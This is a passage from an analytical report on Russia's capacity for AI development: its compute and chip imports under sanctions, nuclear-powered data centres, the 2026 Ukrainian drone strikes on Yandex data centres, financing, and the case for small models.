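Russia could still have used these machines to train a model that was good by the standards of late 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took about 2.8 million chip hours. At the rates in the table, Yandex's three supercomputers would need a little over three months for the same number of calculations. In practice they would take longer, because their A100 chips cannot use the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek relied on and the machines were in two different towns. Russian developers would not have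 had enough computing power for many failed attempts, and the machines are far too weak to train the best American models of 2026.

In September 2026 Sberbank's Gref said that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones and blamed a lack of computing power, Computerra reported. His explanation is plausible, though Sberbank would gain from state help with chips. That gap is small given the difference in hardware, probably because Russian developers can build on what Chinese companies publish.

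The National AI Strategy also calls for Russian supercomputers to reach a total of at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. The 2022 figure matches the combined total of the seven Russian machines then on the Top500, the world ranking of supercomputers. One American machine, Frontier, passed an exaflop that year. The ranking is only a rough guide to AI performance because it tests the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use for simulations. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer reached 0.56 exaflops with 14,400 H100 chips. At that rate, Russia would need to add about 24,000 H100s to its 2022 capacity to meet the target.

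### Getting chips past the sanctions

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began requiring a licence for almost any chip sold to Russia, and it normally refuses to grant one. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These include nearly all advanced AI chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes with American equipment. The European Union, Japan and Taiwan have similar bans. Nvidia closed its Russian business in 2022. Bryanski writes that Western sanctions have hindered Russia's efforts to expand its computing capacity.

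Advanced chips still reach Russia despite sanctions. A dealer in a country without sanctions buys servers, apparently for local use, and a second company ships them to Russia. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia about 1,100 Dell servers with top Nvidia or AMD chips in five months, for about $300 million. That is about $270,000 each, a normal price for a server with eight H100s. If every server held eight chips, this route alone supplied almost 9,000, with over five times the computing power of the five supercomputers in the table. Russia's real capacity is therefore probably several times what its companies have disclosed, though still small next to a single large American site.

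The buyers also have no manufacturer's guarantee, struggle to get spare parts and can suddenly lose their supplier if the United States adds it to a sanctions list. A company that wants 200 chips for a hospital AI assistant can manage despite these problems, but one that needs 20,000 identical chips for a training run can't easily collect them through a dozen intermediaries.

**Chinese chips.** Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious alternative to Nvidia's, since no American company has to agree to the sale. But in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US official, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Developers who switch from Nvidia also have to adapt the software they wrote for its chips.

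Switching from Nvidia to other chips may already be worthwhile for serving models. The Russian IT group T1 tested more than 20 models on several makes of chip and concluded that nothing fully replaces Nvidia, according to Computerra's *Alternatives to Nvidia Are Already Cheaper in Some AI Tasks* (2026). But in some tests of assistants that work with documents, serving cost 2–2.5 times less on other chips, with answers of similar quality. T1 puts the saving on the whole infrastructure at up to 25 percent. That figure is a better guide for a buyer because it includes costs that stay the same, such as buildings and staff. T1 sells IT services and chose the tests itself, but they involve the kind of work a ministry would give an assistant, so they are relevant to the adoption plan.

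**Russian chips.** Russian factories mass-produce only 90–180 nanometre chips, according to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. These numbers are names for manufacturing generations, and a lower number means smaller transistors, the switches that do the calculating. Nvidia's A100 is a 7-nanometre chip with 54 billion transistors. A 90-nanometre factory fits roughly a sixtieth as many on the same area, so matching the A100's transistor count would take about 60 chips of the same size, and they would run more slowly and use much more electricity.

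Russian companies have designed more modern processors, such as Baikal and Elbrus, but they relied on TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped in 2022. Even a good Russian design would need a foreign manufacturer willing to break the sanctions. Smaller chips for cameras or machine tools are a more realistic goal, and they could help with the non-generative AI that the adoption plan also covers. For large models, Russia will depend on imported chips throughout the plan.

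### Data centres and nuclear plants

In his November 2025 speech, Putin asked for new data centres to be located in line with the development of the country's power system. NEI Magazine reports that he named coal power in the Kuzbass, a mining region in Siberia, large hydroelectric dams and nuclear plants as possible sources of electricity. Russia plans to build 38 reactors in less than two decades, mainly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East. They would have almost as much capacity as all its present nuclear plants, or about 28 gigawatts. Putin said this would allow the country to keep expanding its computing power for AI. He also promised mass production of small nuclear plants, both land-based and floating.

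The speech, as reported by NEI Magazine, includes no figure for the data centres' capacity, in megawatts or in chips. The reactors seem likely to supply far more power than Russia's chips could need. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

| | Capacity | H100 chips it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the strategy's 2030 target | 38 megawatts | 24,000 |
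| Floating nuclear plant *Akademik Lomonosov* | 70 megawatts | 44,000 |
| One large modern reactor | 1,200 megawatts | 750,000 |
| All 38 planned reactors | about 28,000 megawatts | 17.5 million |

One large reactor could power about 30 times as many chips as Russia needs for its 2030 target. Russia would build most of the 38 reactors anyway, to supply homes and industry and to replace Soviet-era reactors that are due to close, so the announcement is better evidence about Russian energy policy than about AI.

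Few of the 38 planned reactors will be ready by 2030, the last year of the AI plan. The state nuclear corporation Rosatom took about ten years to build each of the two large units it completed near St Petersburg in 2018 and 2020, so a reactor begun in 2027 would probably miss that date. Building 38 in twenty years also means finishing almost two a year, but Rosatom has lately completed about one large reactor in Russia every two years.

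Small nuclear plants aren't necessarily quicker to build than large ones. Work on the floating plant *Akademik Lomonosov* began in 2007, and it first supplied electricity to Pevek, a port in the far north-east, in December 2019. Rosatom plans to start a 55-megawatt plant on land in Yakutia, in eastern Siberia, in 2028. Building several plants to the same design could shorten construction times, but Rosatom first has to show that it can do so.

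Building a data centre beside an existing nuclear plant is much easier. Rosatom already has one near the Kalinin plant, between Moscow and St Petersburg, with room for up to 48 megawatts of load, which would be enough for the hardware in the first row of the table. Few sites are as convenient, because several parts of the Russian grid are short of power. In 2025 the government banned cryptocurrency mining in ten regions and in the south of Irkutsk Region to save electricity. Cheap hydropower had attracted the miners to Irkutsk, and it would also attract data centres, which would put the same load on the lines.

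Putin argued that small nuclear plants allow computing close to users, since results have to arrive within seconds or fractions of a second. This argument is weak in the case of AI assistants. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel from Moscow to Novosibirsk and back through an ideal cable, and perhaps 50 through a real one. A language model takes several seconds to write a reply, so the user would not notice the added delay. Training is even less sensitive to distance. Driverless trucks do need answers within fractions of a second, but they carry their own computers. Siberian data centres could therefore serve the whole country, as long as they have reliable cables and engineers willing to live there.

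### The attacks on Yandex

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres within four days. The first attack, on the night of 7–8 October, started a fire at the site in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, which housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. The next night drones damaged part of Yandex's largest site, in Kaluga. On the night of 10–11 October they hit the site in Vladimir, which housed a third supercomputer, Galushkin. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026).

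Antoniuk reports that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, at least six of which were damaged. Moscow had claimed that these centres supported Ukraine's army. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the strikes as a new phase in a campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on.

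After the first strike, Yandex's connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal, according to measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks cited in Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). Users had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments, and the voice assistant Alice stopped working in some homes. Some people could not access money they kept with Yandex Pay. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that the failures spread to other organisations that rent Yandex's servers, including news sites, Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

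| Date in 2026 | Stage of the recovery |
|---|---|
| 12 October | Radio Liberty reports that repairs will take months and that new equipment may take up to half a year to arrive |
| 26 October | Yandex announces that the three supercomputers are undamaged and that it has moved them |
| 29 October | All services are back with their main functions |
| 10 November | Cloud customers can reach 97.16 percent of their data |
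| 2 December | Users of the file storage service Disk can reach 99.99 percent of their files, according to Vedomosti |

Yandex restored its main services much faster than it could repair the buildings. It had prepared backup sites, and the digital ministry helped it find more, according to Shadayev, the minister. Three competing cloud companies agreed to take in its customers.

The remaining 2.84 percent of cloud data is permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform, according to a Yandex statement quoted in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The company has since switched on backups by default and is spreading its cloud over new, independent sites in the regions, according to ServerNews' *Access to More Than 97 Percent of Yandex Cloud Data Restored* (2026).

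#### The fate of the supercomputers

Four specialists interviewed by T-invariant, an independent science publication, were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza republished the interviews on 15 October. They argued that the data centres cool their servers with outside air, so fans could have sucked in smoke. Soot conducts electricity, and particles on a circuit board can cause short circuits even if the fire never reaches it. The specialists thought cleaning could take months and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years.

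Yandex then said that all three machines were undamaged and would go on training language models, The Moscow Times reports in *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex's engineers had seen the equipment and the four specialists had not, but a listed company has a strong interest in reassuring investors, and some corrosion appears only after weeks. New speed tests at the new sites would settle whether the machines were damaged. Damaged or not, they did no training in transit and were still not running on 26 October.

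#### The cost of protection

Shadayev's ministry and the defence ministry have discussed how to protect data centres. Air defence would help, but the army needs it elsewhere. Spreading the servers across more sites is cheaper. If the government assistant in the example above ran at two sites and had to keep working if it lost either one, each site would need all 2,000 chips, for a total of 4,000. With five sites of 500 chips each, any four could carry the full load, and the total would be 2,500.

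Yandex uses this approach for its services, but it suits training badly because splitting a training run among five cities loses time on every exchange between them. Large training clusters will therefore remain tempting targets. Distance offers only partial protection, since Ukrainian drones reached Tyumen in western Siberia in 2025. Moving a cluster next to a nuclear plant would solve its power supply problem but create a new danger for the plant.

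Customers now also carry more of the risk. Yandex changed its terms on 10 October so that it is not liable when drone strikes stop it from meeting its obligations, Antoniuk reports. A clinic that loses its AI service in an attack may get no compensation. It therefore needs a backup and staff who can still work without the program, although neither counts towards an adoption indicator.

### Who pays

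In April Putin ordered a financing model that is to draw on the state, companies and the defence sector's resources. Business Magazine does not explain what the defence sector's resources are. They could be money, factories, engineers or army contracts for AI models that ministries can also use. Without a published cost for the adoption plan, nobody outside the government can check whether the federal budget for 2027–2029 covers it.

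A large company can spend much more than the state did on its federal AI project. The project cost the state 24.1 billion roubles over four years, while Yandex invested 115 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yandex's results for the third quarter (2026). Yandex's figure covers the whole group, including its taxis and deliveries. At the price of the servers from India, the 24,000 chips for Russia's supercomputer target would cost about $810 million, or 65 billion roubles at 80 to the dollar. Yandex could pay for them from its 318 billion roubles of cash and short-term deposits.

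Money is therefore not the main obstacle to that target. It matters more for the thousands of hospitals, schools and town halls that must pay to use AI every year.

**War spending.** The 2026 federal budget set aside about 12.9 trillion roubles for national defence, or 35 billion a day. The whole four-year federal AI project cost the state less than one day of that spending. The government can therefore afford AI during the war if Putin insists. But defence spending on this scale leaves ministries competing for the remaining money, and an AI assistant is easier to postpone than pensions or soldiers' pay.

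When a state-owned company pays for AI, the state budget can bear part of the cost through lower tax and dividend income. The state owns just over half of Sberbank, which pays out half of its net profit in dividends. If Sberbank loses 10 billion roubles on an AI project, it pays about 2.5 billion less in profit tax, at a rate of 25 percent. Its net profit falls by 7.5 billion, which reduces the state's dividend by about 1.9 billion. The state therefore bears about 4.4 billion of the loss, although the project doesn't appear in the budget as AI spending.

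The Bank of Russia held its key interest rate at 21 percent from October 2024 to June 2025, and the rate was still 16 percent at the end of 2025. Companies pay more than the key rate. A company that borrows 10 billion roubles for a data centre over five years at 18 percent repays 16 billion in total, compared with 11.5 billion at 5 percent. A longer loan would have smaller payments but does not help much, because chips go out of date quickly and the borrower would still be paying for them when better ones were on sale.

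High interest rates hurt some companies more than others. Yandex has almost no net debt and can invest from its profits, while a regional cloud company or a small developer that wants its own servers has to borrow. The digital ministry has proposed paying in full in advance for contracts on Gosoblako, the state's cloud service, according to a Vedomosti headline of 2 December. A supplier paid in advance does not need a bank loan, but the state, which also has to borrow, takes on the risk that the service never works.

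The attacks have made planning harder. Yandex withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for 2026, but it kept its plans for AI and said it didn't intend to raise investment this year because it had bought spare equipment in advance. Companies without such reserves now have to pay for backup sites to protect their existing services before they can add new ones.

### Can smaller models replace the missing chips?

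In a November speech reported by NEI Magazine, Putin said Russia needs both large foundation models and small models for particular industries. The small models offer a way round the shortage, because a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the calculations for each token. Sorting a ministry's letters by subject, for example, does not require a large model's wider abilities.

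Developers can also make large models cheaper to run with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Sberbank uses this design in GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which generates long texts four times faster, according to Huxiu. The design reduces computation much more than memory use, because the chips still have to store all the parameters.

Some evidence suggests that Russian models are good enough for local work. Computerra's *Russian LLMs Have Secured Top Places in Local Tasks* (2026) reports that ITMO University's open-source team studied the Russian market in November 2026 and found that domestic models rank near the top in local tasks. According to Huxiu, Yandex's internal tests put YandexGPT 5.1 Pro level with leading commercial models in more than 60 percent of certain tasks in Russian. The ITMO result is more useful because Yandex chose its own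 tests and could have picked ones that suit its model.

Neither result shows that a small model can handle difficult cases. A model that answers 95 percent of pension questions correctly might fail mostly on the unusual ones, such as a question from a widow who worked in two countries, when people need the most help. A ministry could send those questions to a larger model or to an official. If one request in ten went to a model that needed ten times as much computing, the total would be about 1.9 times what the small model would need alone, and less than a fifth of what the large model would need to handle every request.

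Small models do not remove the need for large ones, because developers often train them on a large model's answers. The large model can be a Chinese one, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, unless the government requires a sovereign model. In that case, a Russian company has to train the small model from scratch. This takes far less hardware than training a large model, but the developer needs good training data and can't simply copy a Chinese model's abilities.

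The savings from small models may also disappear as use grows. An agent that makes ten calls for each request cancels the gain from using a model a tenth of the size. The case for small models is therefore strong for the narrow tasks that ministries and clinics have now, but weak for Putin's goal of using agents in most management and production processes.
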